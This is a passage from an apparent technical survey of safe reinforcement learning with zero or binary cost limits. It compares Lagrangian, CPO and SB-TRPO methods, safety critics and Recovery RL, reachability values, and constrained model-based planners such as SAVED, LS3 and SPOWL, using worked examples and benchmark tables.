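If the yard is the whole problem, this does no harm. With d = 0, the Lagrangian is 6 + (4 − 0.1λ)p, and any λ above 40 makes the agent take the long route, which is now the right answer, so a designer could simply set λ to a million.

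A limit of zero causes a problem when the agent has to learn, because the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. Each update adds η × C(π), which is never negative. If the step size η is 0.01 and an untrained agent averages 50 violations per episode, each update adds 0.5. The multiplier reaches 100 after 200 updates and stays at least that high even if the agent then learns to avoid every violation. Under a limit of 25, an agent that had improved to 10 violations per episode would lower the multiplier by 0.15 per update. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) conclude in *SB-TRPO* that Lagrangian methods become very sensitive to the multiplier's starting value when the limit is zero. If it is too low, the agent may remain unsafe, and if it is too high, the agent may never learn the task. CSPO doesn't solve this problem, because it updates its multiplier the same way and its theory assumes that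 some policy stays strictly below the limit.

Guarantees about the amount of data also fail when there is no spare room. Bai and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to 1/φ², so halving the spare room quadruples the requirement, and with no spare room the bound is infinite. The "zero constraint violation" in their paper's title means that the final policy's average cost does not exceed the limit at all. The policy can still visit forbidden states if the limit allows some visits. The algorithm keeps the average cost within the limit by training under a tighter one. In the yard, an agent that aims for 0.045 can overshoot by 0.005 and still satisfy a limit of 0.05. This method doesn't work when the real limit is zero, because no tighter limit is possible.

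CPO has a different problem, which is that it takes only recovery steps and ignores the reward until a policy with no violations is within reach of a single update. Wagner and colleagues show with a two-state example that this can trap it permanently. In simplified form, all the reward is in a second room, where one action is safe and the other risks a violation. An untrained agent enters the room half the time and then acts at random. The ideal agent would always enter and always choose the safe action. But as long as the agent has any chance of choosing the risky action, entering more often increases the risk of a violation. CPO's updates therefore never raise the probability of entering, and the agent's return never exceeds half of what is possible.

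### Asking for only part of the safety gain

Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), the method Wagner and colleagues propose, has neither a price nor separate recovery steps. At each update it works out the lowest cost, c*, that any policy in the trust region could achieve. It then looks for the highest return among policies that achieve at least a fixed fraction β of that improvement:

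C(new) ≤ C(old) − β (C(old) − c*).

If the current cost is 0.10 and the lowest cost within reach is 0.06, CPO's recovery step lowers the cost to 0.06. With β = 0.75, SB-TRPO needs to lower it only to 0.07, which leaves room to earn more reward. In the two-room example, the agent can become more careful inside the room without having to avoid it.

The practical version calculates two updates, one that raises the return as much as possible and one that lowers the cost as much as possible, and takes their weighted average. Suppose the reward update would raise the cost by 0.02 and the cost update would lower it by 0.04. The average must achieve 75% of that reduction, or 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03. The smallest weight on the cost update that achieves this is (0.02 + 0.03)/(0.02 + 0.04), or about 0.83, so the program uses that weight.

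Wagner and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and exact calculations, the cost converges to the lowest achievable value. If β is less than 1, the return also converges to the highest that any policy with that cost can achieve. Setting β to 1 gives the same behaviour as CPO with a cost limit of zero, and the guarantee about the return no longer holds.

SB-TRPO was compared with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of zero, and each method was trained five times. The table shows five of the tasks and four of the methods. Each cell gives the share of episodes without a violation, followed by the average return when episodes with a violation count as 0.

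| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, driving in circles | 99%; 7.5 | 86%; 7.5 | 81%; 11 | 99%; 0.96 |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 68%; 1.6 | 47%; 1.3 | 79%; 0.09 | 86%; −1.3 |
| Car, reaching goals | 66%; 1.4 | 45%; 1.2 | 75%; 0.23 | 82%; −0.73 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 100%; 860 | 58%; 510 | 60%; 72 | 100%; 880 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 98%; 48 | 57%; 18 | 33%; 1.3 | 99%; −3.8 |

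CPO was at least as safe as SB-TRPO on all five tasks, but on four of them it barely did the task or did worse than doing nothing. In videos of the goal task, CPO's car stayed away from the area containing the hazards and the goals. The update directions support the explanation that recovery steps cause this poor performance. On the circle task, CPO's updates were mostly perpendicular to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, so they left the return unchanged or reduced it. Most of SB-TRPO's updates were 60 to 70 degrees from the gradient, close enough to raise the return. CPO doesn't always get stuck, though, since it succeeded with the hopper.

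No method came close to satisfying the limit on the goal tasks. SB-TRPO had a violation in about a third of its episodes and an average cost of 18 per episode, which would pass the usual limit of 25 but is far from zero. The proof gives the same final cost and return for every β below 1, but in the experiments, raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 made the agents safer and reduced their reward along a nearly straight line. This suggests that training ended well before the policies converged as the theorem describes, and that β worked as another way to trade safety against reward.

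A small positive limit would restore some slack, but it did not solve the problem either, because an agent has no incentive to eliminate violations that the limit allows. When Wagner and colleagues trained CPO on the circle task with a limit of 15 violations per episode, its return from safe episodes rose from 0.96 to 8.3, but the share of safe episodes fell from 99% to 54%. For the swimmer, that share fell from 99% to 0.1%.

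The SB-TRPO paper attributes the remaining violations partly to noisy gradients and partly to the cost signal. Since the indicator in the goal tasks doesn't measure distance to a hazard, most updates contain little information about near misses. The paper recommends combining SB-TRPO with separate safeguards when the agent is in use.

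## Foreseeing violations from a 0/1 signal

A robot that is moving too fast to stop before a wall has an indicator value of 0 at every step until it hits the wall. To prevent the collision, the robot needs an estimate of future risk, which it has to learn from the indicator's zeros and ones.

### The safety critic

A *safety critic* is a neural network that takes a state and an action and estimates the discounted probability of a future violation if the agent takes that action and then follows its usual policy. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues trained one using only a label for unsafe states, such as those in which a walking robot has fallen over. Recovery RL uses the same kind of critic.

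Let c be the indicator's value in the current state s, and let s′ and a′ be the next state and action. The critic Q should satisfy

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

In a forbidden state, c is 1 and so is Q. The factor 1 − c removes any later risk from Q, because the episode ends at the first violation. In any other state, Q is γ times its average value one step later. If a robot is certain to hit a wall and γ is 0.95, Q is 1 at the wall, 0.95 one step before, 0.90 two steps before and 0.86 three steps before.

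The network learns these values from recorded transitions by reducing the squared error

½ × (Q(s, a) − [c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]])²

The part in square brackets is the target. The program computes it with a slowly changing copy of the network to keep training stable. The network first learns to return 1 in forbidden states. The target is then near 0.95 for the states just before them, near 0.90 for the states before those, and so on, so the warning spreads backwards about one step at a time.

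The estimate also depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. If the data come from a reckless policy, even a cautious action looks dangerous, because reckless actions follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which the agent rejects actions that the critic rates as too risky. They first do this in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, then reuse the critic on a new task.

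### How Recovery RL uses the critic

Rejecting risky actions works only if the policy sometimes proposes a safe one. Thananjeyan and colleagues add a second policy for the cases in which it doesn't. In Recovery RL, the *task policy* tries only to earn reward, and the *recovery policy* tries only to lower the critic's estimate of risk. The method works as follows:

1. Before the task begins, people collect transitions that include violations. For the navigation tasks, they started the robot in random places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. The critic and the recovery policy train on these data.
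2. At each step of the task, the task policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk. If the estimate is no higher than a threshold ε, the robot takes the action.
3. If the estimate is above ε, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. One version of this policy outputs an action directly. Another uses a learned dynamics model to search for a sequence of actions with low total risk.
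4. The program stores the result and continues training the critic and both policies.

The critic scores actions as well as states, so the switch happens before the robot takes a risky action. If it scored only states, the switch could not happen until the robot had reached a risky state.

Suppose the task policy proposes moving right, towards a wall, and the recovery policy moves the robot left instead. If the program stored "left" with the result, the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and could repeat it at every step. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the action as "right" in the task policy's data. In those data, moving right near the wall carries the robot left and brings little reward, so the task policy learns to propose something else. The critic and the recovery policy still train on the action the robot took. Without relabelling, the agent rarely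 completed the task.

### Results in simulation and on a robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. In three, a robot is given its position and has to get around obstacles or through a maze. In the fourth, it has to get through a maze using only images. The other two are versions of the block-lifting task, and in one of these the gripper must also avoid a second arm that moves back and forth.

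Each method's score was its number of successes divided by its number of violations, after adding 1 to both counts. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the best of five earlier methods. It scored 3 times as high as the best earlier method on a surgical robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. Four of the five earlier methods used the same pretrained critic, so Recovery RL's advantage over those four comes mostly from handing control to a separate policy.

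The score exaggerates small differences when violations are rare. An agent with 500 successes scores 501 if it has no violations and 250.5 if it has one. Recovery RL still does better when successes and violations are counted separately, since the earlier methods tended to complete a similar number of tasks with many more violations. On the two block tasks, however, only the version of Recovery RL that planned with a dynamics model clearly beat the earlier methods. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

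Pretraining was essential. For the block task without the moving arm, the agent had 20,000 offline transitions, of which 363 contained a violation. It still did well with 1,000 transitions, but much worse with fewer. If violations were equally common in the set of 1,000, about 18 examples of toppled blocks were enough. Leaving out pretraining did much more harm than stopping updates to the critic and the recovery policy once the task had begun.

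The remaining violations had different causes on different tasks. In the position-based maze and the simpler block task, the recovery policy was already in control during 83% to 98% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot did not escape. Some of those warnings may have come too late to help. On the surgical robot's obstacle task, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations.

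### How far ahead an exact critic warns

Even an error-free critic can give too little warning, because discounting shrinks its estimate of distant violations. If a violation is certain and k steps away, the exact value is γ^k, and the recovery policy takes over only when this is greater than ε.

With a discount of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.8, the critic flags a violation that is certain to happen if it is at most four steps away, since 0.95⁴ is 0.81 and 0.95⁵ is 0.77. With a discount of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.7, it misses such a violation even one step away, because 0.55 is below 0.7. Wilcox and colleagues used both pairs when they ran Recovery RL as a baseline for LS3. The table compares their settings with some of those in the original experiments.

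| Experiment | Discount γ | Threshold ε | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS3 baseline, navigation | 0.95 | 0.8 | 4 steps |
| LS3 baseline, pushing blocks | 0.75 | 0.7 | 1 step |
| LS3 baseline, reaching and cable routing | 0.55 | 0.7 | none |
| Recovery RL, maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| Recovery RL, lifting a block, with planning | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps |
| Recovery RL, surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps |

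These counts follow the recursion above, which assigns the cost to the current state. If a program assigns it to the next state instead, every warning is one step longer, so the first pair gives five steps and the second gives one.

The pair with no warning was the best of the three or four that Wilcox and colleagues tried for the reaching task. The baseline's violation rate on that task was 14.2% with the recovery policy and 14.6% without it, roughly what we would expect if the recovery policy seldom acted in time. A learned critic can still trigger a switch by overestimating the risk, and Recovery RL makes overestimates more likely by training two critics and using the higher estimate.

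The threshold also has to account for violations that are likely but not certain. If an action leads to a violation with probability q after k steps, its value is q × γᵏ. With the first pair, the critic flags a 90% likely violation only up to two steps ahead, and it never flags an 80% likely one. With the surgical robot's much stricter settings, an exact critic would have flagged any action with more than a 9% chance of a collision at the next step. The robot's collisions therefore suggest errors in the learned critic, unless they were unlikely accidents.

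A designer can choose the settings based on how much warning the robot needs. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second, with time steps of 0.1 seconds, and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 1 metre to stop, but a four-step warning comes when the wall is 0.8 metres away. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 gives a six-step warning, at 1.2 metres, which leaves enough room to stop.

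A higher discount also gives an earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too high, the estimated risk spreads over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart. *SGPC* points out that a systematic error in the critic has a similar effect to changing the threshold. If the estimates are 0.05 too low, a threshold of 0.8 works like one of 0.85, and the warning shrinks from four steps to three. *SGPC* corrects for the difference between the average estimate and the average cost in recent runs, but a single correction cannot fix errors that vary from state to state.

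### Replacing the bit with a distance

A 0/1 cost has another drawback, which Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe. An agent learns about danger only by experiencing it, so once it has learned to avoid violations, it stops receiving the signal that taught it to. Their alternative is a number that rises as the agent approaches danger. In its simplest form, it is

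φ = σ + d_min − d − k × (rate of change of d)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest safe distance, and σ and k are positive constants that the designer tunes. Let d_min be 0.4 metres, σ 0.1 and k 0.5. A robot standing 1 metre from an obstacle has a φ of −0.5, but if it is approaching at 2 metres per second, φ is +0.5. The policy must bring φ down whenever it is positive. In tests on Safety Gym and simulated driving, the trained policies had no violations.

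This formula requires the designer to decide how much speed should count. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control engineering, learns the consequences of speed instead. The user provides a *signed distance* ℓ(s), which is positive inside the forbidden set and negative outside it. For the round robot and the post, ℓ is 0.4 metres minus the distance between their centres. The value of a state is then the highest ℓ on the path that follows:

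V(s) = max{ℓ(s), V(s′)}

If the robot passes the post with ℓ equal to −0.5, −0.2, −0.05 and then −0.3, the value at the start is −0.05, so the robot will clear the post by 5 centimetres. If it will overlap the post by 2 centimetres, the value is +0.02 from the first step, however far away the post is. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) explains that this turns a constraint on every future state into a constraint on the starting state. The safest policy minimises V.

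Applying this recursion repeatedly may not correct a bad initial guess. Suppose a robot circles for ever at ℓ = −0.5 and the network starts with V = 1 everywhere. The larger of −0.5 and 1 is 1, so the estimate never changes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe the standard remedy, which Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(s) + γ × max{ℓ(s), V(s′)}

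With γ = 0.9, the estimate for the circling robot falls from 1 to 0.85, then to 0.715, and eventually reaches −0.5.

But discounting again limits how far ahead the value can warn of a violation. Suppose a robot moves 10 centimetres closer to a forbidden zone at each step and ends 5 centimetres inside it. With γ = 0.9, the exact discounted value is positive only for the last two steps before the violation; with γ = 0.99, it is positive for the last nine. Programs therefore usually raise γ towards 1 during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different recursion that converges without changing which states count as safe.

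### What a distance requires of the user

*CrossSafe* (2026), which uses reachability values to filter a robot's actions, requires the signed distance to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. An indicator doesn't meet this requirement because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary.

Some rules are easy to convert to a signed distance. For toppled blocks, the user can take the tilt angle minus 15 degrees, and for a speed limit, the speed minus the limit. Other rules have no obvious distance, such as a rule against collisions that a program can only recognise with a trained classifier. With several constraints, the user can take the largest of the signed distances, but then has to decide how 5 degrees from toppling compares with 5 centimetres from a wall. This is still easier than designing a shaped cost, because without discounting,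 only the sign determines which states are safe.

A signal can also combine a binary indicator with continuous measurements. In one task from Chen, Li and colleagues, a humanoid robot had to avoid moving obstacles. The signal was 1 if an obstacle hit the robot, and otherwise combined the robot's balance with its distance to the obstacle. A contact sensor therefore detected the violation, and the distance provided the warning.

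The traditional method computes reachability values on a grid, and ten grid points for each of that robot's 37 degrees of freedom would make 10³⁷ combinations. Chen, Li and colleagues instead train a network. To spread warnings faster, they use the largest ℓ over many steps of a recorded run (about 100 on average with their main setting), where the standard method looks one step ahead. Their method identified unsafe states and estimated margins more accurately than one-step training, in simulation and on the physical robot. It still needs recordings of failures. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that methods of this kind need many samples, which is a problem if the robot has to be safe while it collects them.

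Recent evidence is mixed on whether a distance is necessary. In *COP-Q* (2026), a method that did well with graded safety signals lost its advantage with a 0/1 signal for falling, and its training became unstable for a hopping robot and a humanoid. But *Arrive and Survive* (2026) improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation and walking tasks using only the fact that an episode had ended in failure. The method it builds on was too optimistic because it did not account for the future steps lost when an episode ended in failure.

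*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also avoids distances, by estimating the discounted chance that the agent reaches a known safe set before any violation. Discounting makes a late arrival count for less but never reduces it to zero, so the same states have a positive value with or without discounting. A learned estimate is rarely exactly 0, though, so a designer would probably still need a threshold.

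### One value for the task and for safety

A reachability value shows how to stay safe but not how to do the task. The usual solution is a safety filter, which overrides the task policy near danger, much as Recovery RL does. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that a task policy that ignores safety keeps pushing against such a filter, which makes the robot's movements jerky. They train one policy on a single value that combines both aims. Their safety margin g has the opposite sign to ℓ, so positive means safe. Leaving out the disturbances that they also model, the recursion is

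Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) × min{r, g} + γ × min{r + E[best next Q], Q_safe(s, a)}

where r is the reward and Q_safe is the discounted reachability value of the current policy. When γ is close to 1, the second term dominates, and safety acts as a cap on the value of the task. If one action promises a return of 50 but has a safety value of −2, it is worth about −2. An action with a return of 8 and a safety value of 20 is worth about 8, so the agent prefers it.

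The cap can also lower the value of safe actions. A safe action with a return of 50 and a safety value of 0.3 is worth only 0.3. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the margin by a large constant K. If rewards are at most 1 per step, γ is 0.99, and the safe policy that comes closest to danger has a safety value of 0.1, their formula gives a K of 1,010. For problems with finitely many states, they prove that if K is large enough and certain other assumptions hold, training that starts close enough to a safe solution converges to the best return a safe policy can achieve.

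They tested a neural-network version on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary disturbed a walking, hopping or balancing robot. Each method had five training runs and 1,500 test episodes per task. The table gives the average return, then the average cost, for four of the tasks.

| Task | Rao and colleagues | Separate safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267; 0.03 | 1,170; 0 | 1,074; 0.97 |
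| Two-legged walker | 2,870; 0 | 973; 0 | 3,963; 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 1,783; 0 | 986; 0.01 | 2,214; 153 |
| Two-legged walker, speed limit | 1,842; 0.01 | 547; 0.35 | 1,583; 1.56 |

The new method's average cost never exceeded 0.03, and it earned more reward than the safety filter on ten of the 11 tasks. The Lagrangian methods sometimes earned more reward, but often with violations. The cost of 153 probably comes from a single bad training run, since the spread between runs was more than twice the average.

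These tasks suit the method because height, tilt and speed all provide a natural margin. The margin contains more information than a 0/1 cost, which may explain part of the method's advantage over the Lagrangian methods. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the neural-network version loses the strict guarantee, that a very large K can make training unstable, and that continuous margins and full knowledge of the state are often unavailable outside the laboratory. For example, a robot that works from camera images may lack both a continuous margin and full knowledge of the state.

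## Checking constraints on predicted states during planning

A program can usually evaluate the constraint indicator on the current state because the robot's sensors or the simulator supply the necessary data. A planner has to evaluate it on predicted states, which may not contain enough detail, so most planners use an estimate. A plan that satisfies the constraint on the predicted states, according to this estimate, may still lead the real robot to violate it. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, describes one such planner as enforcing safety "in the learned model rather than in the environment".

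To compare plans for safety, a planner has to predict the states each plan leads to and check the constraint there. Even an exact reading of the current state cannot distinguish between the plans, because they all start from that state. Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Triggered Search* that two plans can begin from the same camera image even though one crosses an obstacle and the other goes around it. A check on that image gives both plans the same score.

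### When the check can be exact

The check on a predicted state is exact if the planner has the exact dynamics and a formula for the constraint that uses only quantities in that state. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins et al., 2026) tests a planner under these conditions. In the simulation, a point moves according to a known equation, and each constraint is a distance to the edge of a known region.

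An accurate simulator can replace the equation. In a second experiment, the same planner had to push a block to a goal. Contact makes that motion hard to describe with an equation, but the physics engine could simulate each candidate plan and compute the exact position at every step. For a physical robot, the check is only as accurate as the simulator. If the real system is also random, even a perfect simulator can give only the probability of a violation.

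Checking a constraint on predicted states requires an accurate model of the dynamics as well as a formula for the constraint. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) gives safety rules for a cart that balances a pole, such as keeping the cart between two limits and the pole's angle below a maximum. A program can apply these rules to any state that contains the cart's position and the pole's angle, whether a sensor measured them or a model predicted them. But if the prediction is wrong, the result may not hold for the state the system actually reaches. For example, the round robot touches the post at (2, 1) when their centres are 0.4 metres apart. If the model predicts that the robot will stop at (2.5, 1), the indicator is 0, but if the robot actually stops at (2.38, 1), it has hit the post.

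### Model predictive control and the cross-entropy method

Most planners in this field use *model predictive control*. At each step, the planner searches for the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, takes only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. If the model predicted a move of 10 centimetres and the robot moved 8, the next plan starts from the true position, so errors do not build up over the whole episode.

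A planner ignores everything beyond its horizon, which is a weakness when the horizon is short. For example, if a robot needs 1 metre to stop but its plan covers only 0.8 metres, a wall will appear in the plan too late for the robot to stop. Some planners therefore require the last state of the plan to meet a condition, such as lying in a safe set.

To search for a sequence of actions, many planners use the *cross-entropy method*:

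1. Draw several hundred action sequences at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.
2. Run each sequence through the dynamics model and score the predicted states.
3. Keep the sequences with the best scores, called the *elites*.
4. Fit a new Gaussian to the elites and repeat, so that later samples cluster around good plans.

The method needs a score for each action sequence but no gradient, so it can use an indicator that jumps from 0 to 1. It also requires many predictions. In the pushing task for LS3, Wilcox and colleagues drew 1,000 sequences in each of five rounds and simulated each sequence 20 times over three steps, which makes 300,000 predicted states for each action the robot takes. The program can read the true indicator only for the robot's one current state.

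### The user's own indicator on predicted positions

Three planners from 2019 to 2021 had to estimate progressively more of the constraint check. SAVED (Thananjeyan et al., 2019) estimates the least, because the user supplies the indicator function and the planner applies it directly to predicted states. This is possible because the states are short lists of physical quantities. In the navigation tasks, for example, a state is a position and a velocity, and the user knows where the obstacles are.

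SAVED still has to learn the dynamics, which it models with an ensemble of five neural networks. Each network predicts a range of possible next states. The width of the range represents randomness in the robot's motion, while disagreement between the networks indicates a lack of data. The planner simulates each action sequence several times with different random draws and applies the indicator to every predicted state. It discards the sequence if the share of simulations with a violation exceeds 1 − β, where the user chooses β. With β = 0.8 and 20 simulations, the planner discards a sequence if five or more simulations are unsafe. With β = 1, it discards a sequence if any simulation is unsafe.

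This is a joint chance constraint on the plan. It does not directly limit the violation probability for the whole episode, which may contain dozens of successive plans.

SAVED also requires the last state of every simulation to be in a safe set, made up of states close to those the robot visited on earlier successful runs. The robot has completed the task from nearby states before, so it can probably do so again. The set begins with states from the demonstrations and grows with each successful run. The robot may try something new along the way, as long as its plan leads back to the set.

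In the three navigation tasks with obstacles, Thananjeyan and colleagues set β to 1, and the robot never violated the constraint during training. On the surgical robot, they set β to 0.8. The arm occasionally strayed more than a centimetre from the demonstrated paths while learning to tie the knot, but more than 75% of its first 50 attempts succeeded. After about an hour of training, it tied the knot in all 20 test trials, averaging 22 steps compared with 34 in the demonstrations.

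Because the user supplies the indicator, SAVED needs no examples of violations, unlike a planner that has to learn the indicator. All 100 of SAVED's knot-tying demonstrations were safe.

### A learned indicator and the worst prediction

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the user has no formula for the constraint. The only constraint signal is a 0 or 1 at each step the robot actually takes, and the program must learn both the dynamics and the indicator from the data collected on those steps.

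The indicator is a set of 400 small decision trees. Violations are rare, so a classifier could achieve high accuracy by classifying every state as safe. To prevent this, the program stores safe and unsafe states separately and limits the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in training.

The dynamics model is an ensemble of four or five networks, which generally predict slightly different paths for the same plan. The planner averages the rewards over these paths but uses the worst-case cost. If even one network predicts that the robot will be in a hazard at some step, that step counts as a violation. This makes the planner most conservative where the networks disagree, which tends to be where there is little data.

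The "robust" cross-entropy method also discards unsafe plans before the planner chooses its elites. A simpler method subtracts the same large penalty from the score of every unsafe plan, which can leave some of them among the elites. Suppose a robot earns more reward the farther it moves, a hazard begins 1 metre ahead, and the planner samples moves of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 metres and keeps up to five elites. With the penalty, the elites are the two safe moves and the three longest unsafe ones, because an equal penalty doesn't change how the unsafe moves rank against each other. Their average is 1.18 metres, so the next round of samples centres on a point inside the hazard. The robust method keeps only 0.8 and 0.9, so the next round centres on 0.85 metres.

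If no plan is safe, the planner keeps the plans with the lowest predicted cost. It discounts costs by a factor of 0.4 per step, so a violation two steps later counts 16% as much. This favors plans that delay the violation, which leaves the robot time to find a better plan.

Liu and colleagues compared this planner with two others that used the same learned models but subtracted penalties. One used the ordinary cross-entropy method, and the other tried 5,000 random sequences. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps on each Safety Gym task, averaged over three training runs.

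| Task | Robust cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with penalty | Random search with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point Goal 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car Goal 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car Goal 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The safer planner earned slightly less reward. Since all three planners relied on the same kind of model and classifier, the reduction in violations came mostly from how the safer planner used its estimates. On Point Goal 2, which has more obstacles, the robot still violated the constraint on 2.3% of steps.

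These tasks were a fairly easy test of the learned indicator. Liu and colleagues replaced the simulated lidar readings with the relative coordinates of nearby objects, which are easier for a model to predict. With those coordinates, a user could have written the hazard check by hand.

### Planning from camera images

LS3 (Wilcox et al., 2021) works only from camera images, which an encoder compresses into latent states of 32 numbers. To predict and evaluate future states, it uses a constraint classifier, a goal classifier, and learned estimates of the dynamics, the later reward and the safe set.

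Let z₀ be the encoding of the current image and z₁, z₂ and so on the latent states that the dynamics model predicts. Let G be the output of the goal classifier and V the estimated reward after the plan ends. For a horizon of H steps, LS3 looks for the actions that

maximise E[G(z₁) + … + G(z_{H−1}) + V(z_H)]

subject to P(z_H is in the safe set) ≥ q

and P(zᵢ violates the constraint) ≤ δ for i = 0, 1, …, H − 1.

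The horizon was 3 to 5 steps, the tolerance δ was 0.2, and each plan was simulated 20 times to estimate the probabilities. Unlike in SAVED, the tolerance applies to each predicted state separately, so the risk over three steps could add up to 0.6. The last state, z_H, only has to satisfy the safe-set condition.

The safe set is another classifier, which Wilcox and colleagues train to recognise states from successful runs. The training target for a state is 1 if the state belongs to a successful run, and otherwise a fraction of the classifier's output for the next state. This gives a state that leads into the safe set a positive target even if the run failed. A plain classifier would mislabel some good states, because a run can start in a safe place and fail later.

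The constraint classifier needs examples of violations. For the navigation task, the training data included 50 successful demonstrations and 50 runs in which a program steered the robot straight at the obstacle. The pushing task used 500 successful demonstrations and 300 runs with random or unsafe behaviour. Once the robot begins to act on its own, the algorithm adds the true indicator value from every real step to the training data. It retrains the classifier after every ten runs (five on the physical robot). This value comes too late to prevent a violation, but it gives the classifier a correct label to train on, which can improve later estimates.

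The table shows results over all training runs in simulation, with and without the safe-set condition. Each cell gives the success rate, then the violation rate.

| Task | LS3 | LS3 without the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation round an obstacle | 98.8%; 0.5% | 81.8%; 1.9% |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 87.0%; 10.2% | 73.6%; 24.7% |
| Pushing three blocks | 64.8%; 10.7% | 36.6%; 12.2% |

The safe set improved both measures on every task and more than halved the violation rate in navigation and reaching. This is a large effect for a condition on a single state, and it suggests that a three-step plan misses a lot.

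The Recovery RL baseline violated constraints less often than LS3 in navigation (0.1%) and pushing (5.4%). Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to Recovery RL's lower success rate, which was 46.6% in pushing, since an agent that makes little progress spends less time near the hazards. On the physical robot, LS3 learned to route the cable faster than the demonstrator did, with fewer violations than two baselines that never learned the task.

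In further tests on the pushing task, a lower tolerance generally led to fewer violations. A horizon of three steps worked best. A long horizon made the robot unreliable because the dynamics model's errors accumulated, while a one-step horizon left it unable to improve much on what it had already done. The three planners' settings fit this pattern, although the planners faced different tasks.

| | SAVED | Robust cross-entropy | LS3 |
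|---|---|---|---|
| State | Physical quantities | Sensor readings and object coordinates | 32 numbers encoded from images |
| Indicator on predictions | The user's own | Learned | Learned |
| Condition on the last state | Close to a past success | None | In a learned safe set |
| Horizon in steps | 10–25 | 8 | 3–5 |

### World models with a cost estimate

More recent planners mostly use *world models*, which are learned dynamics models that predict latent states and often rewards and costs as well. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents a planner of this kind called SPOWL. Like LS3, SPOWL plans only three steps ahead in a latent space, but it accounts for what happens after those steps by estimating future cost instead of using a safe set.

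Latyshev and colleagues found that no fixed limit on a plan's cost worked well. A limit of one violation over the three predicted steps would still allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. If the limit also covers the estimate of later cost, the planner rejects nearly every plan early in training, because the agent is still unsafe and the estimates are high.

SPOWL compares its plans with a policy that it trains separately under a strict cost limit. It simulates that policy and calculates its average predicted reward and cost. A new plan must have at least as high a predicted reward and no higher a predicted cost. Before acting, SPOWL makes the same comparison between the plan's first action and the policy's action, and uses the policy's action instead if the plan's is worse on either measure. In the tests, more than 60% of actions came from planning.

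SPOWL keeps Liu and colleagues' worst-case rule for the cost of each predicted step but averages the ensemble's estimates of later cost. When Latyshev and colleagues trained those estimates on the ensemble's highest value, the estimates became too high and performance fell. Training them on the lowest value led to dangerous constraint violations.

The table compares SPOWL with SafeDreamer, an earlier safe planner with a world model, and with TD-MPC2, which does not use the cost. Each cell lists the average return followed by the average cost per episode after 5 million training steps on Safety-Gymnasium.

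| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 26.9; 1.5 | 12.0; 10.3 | 27.5; 52.3 |
| Point Goal 2 | 13.7; 4.8 | 5.2; 0 | 27.4; 179 |
| Point Button 1 | 10.0; 5.4 | 0.1; 0.3 | 33.4; 103.3 |
| Car Goal 1 | 31.3; 1.0 | 6.6; 0 | 34.8; 51.2 |
| Doggo (four-legged) Goal 1 | 19.0; 0.3 | 1.1; 0 | 27.9; 72.6 |

On Point Goal 1 and Car Goal 1, SPOWL removed at least 97% of the cost and kept at least 90% of the return. On the tasks with more obstacles or buttons, it lost at least half the return. SafeDreamer often had a cost of zero but barely did the task. The comparison may be unfair to SafeDreamer, which is best known for its results with camera images but was given lists of sensor readings here. SPOWL cannot yet use images, and it still violates the constraint early in training.

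### Checking plans from images in 2026

Deng and colleagues start with a world model and a policy that other researchers had trained to reach goals from images, without regard to safety. They leave both unchanged and add a small network that estimates the risk of each stretch of a plan. They train this network on predicted latent states, with labels from the simulator, so that it can adapt to the world model's typical errors. LS3 instead trained its classifier on encodings of real images, although its planner then applied the classifier to predictions.

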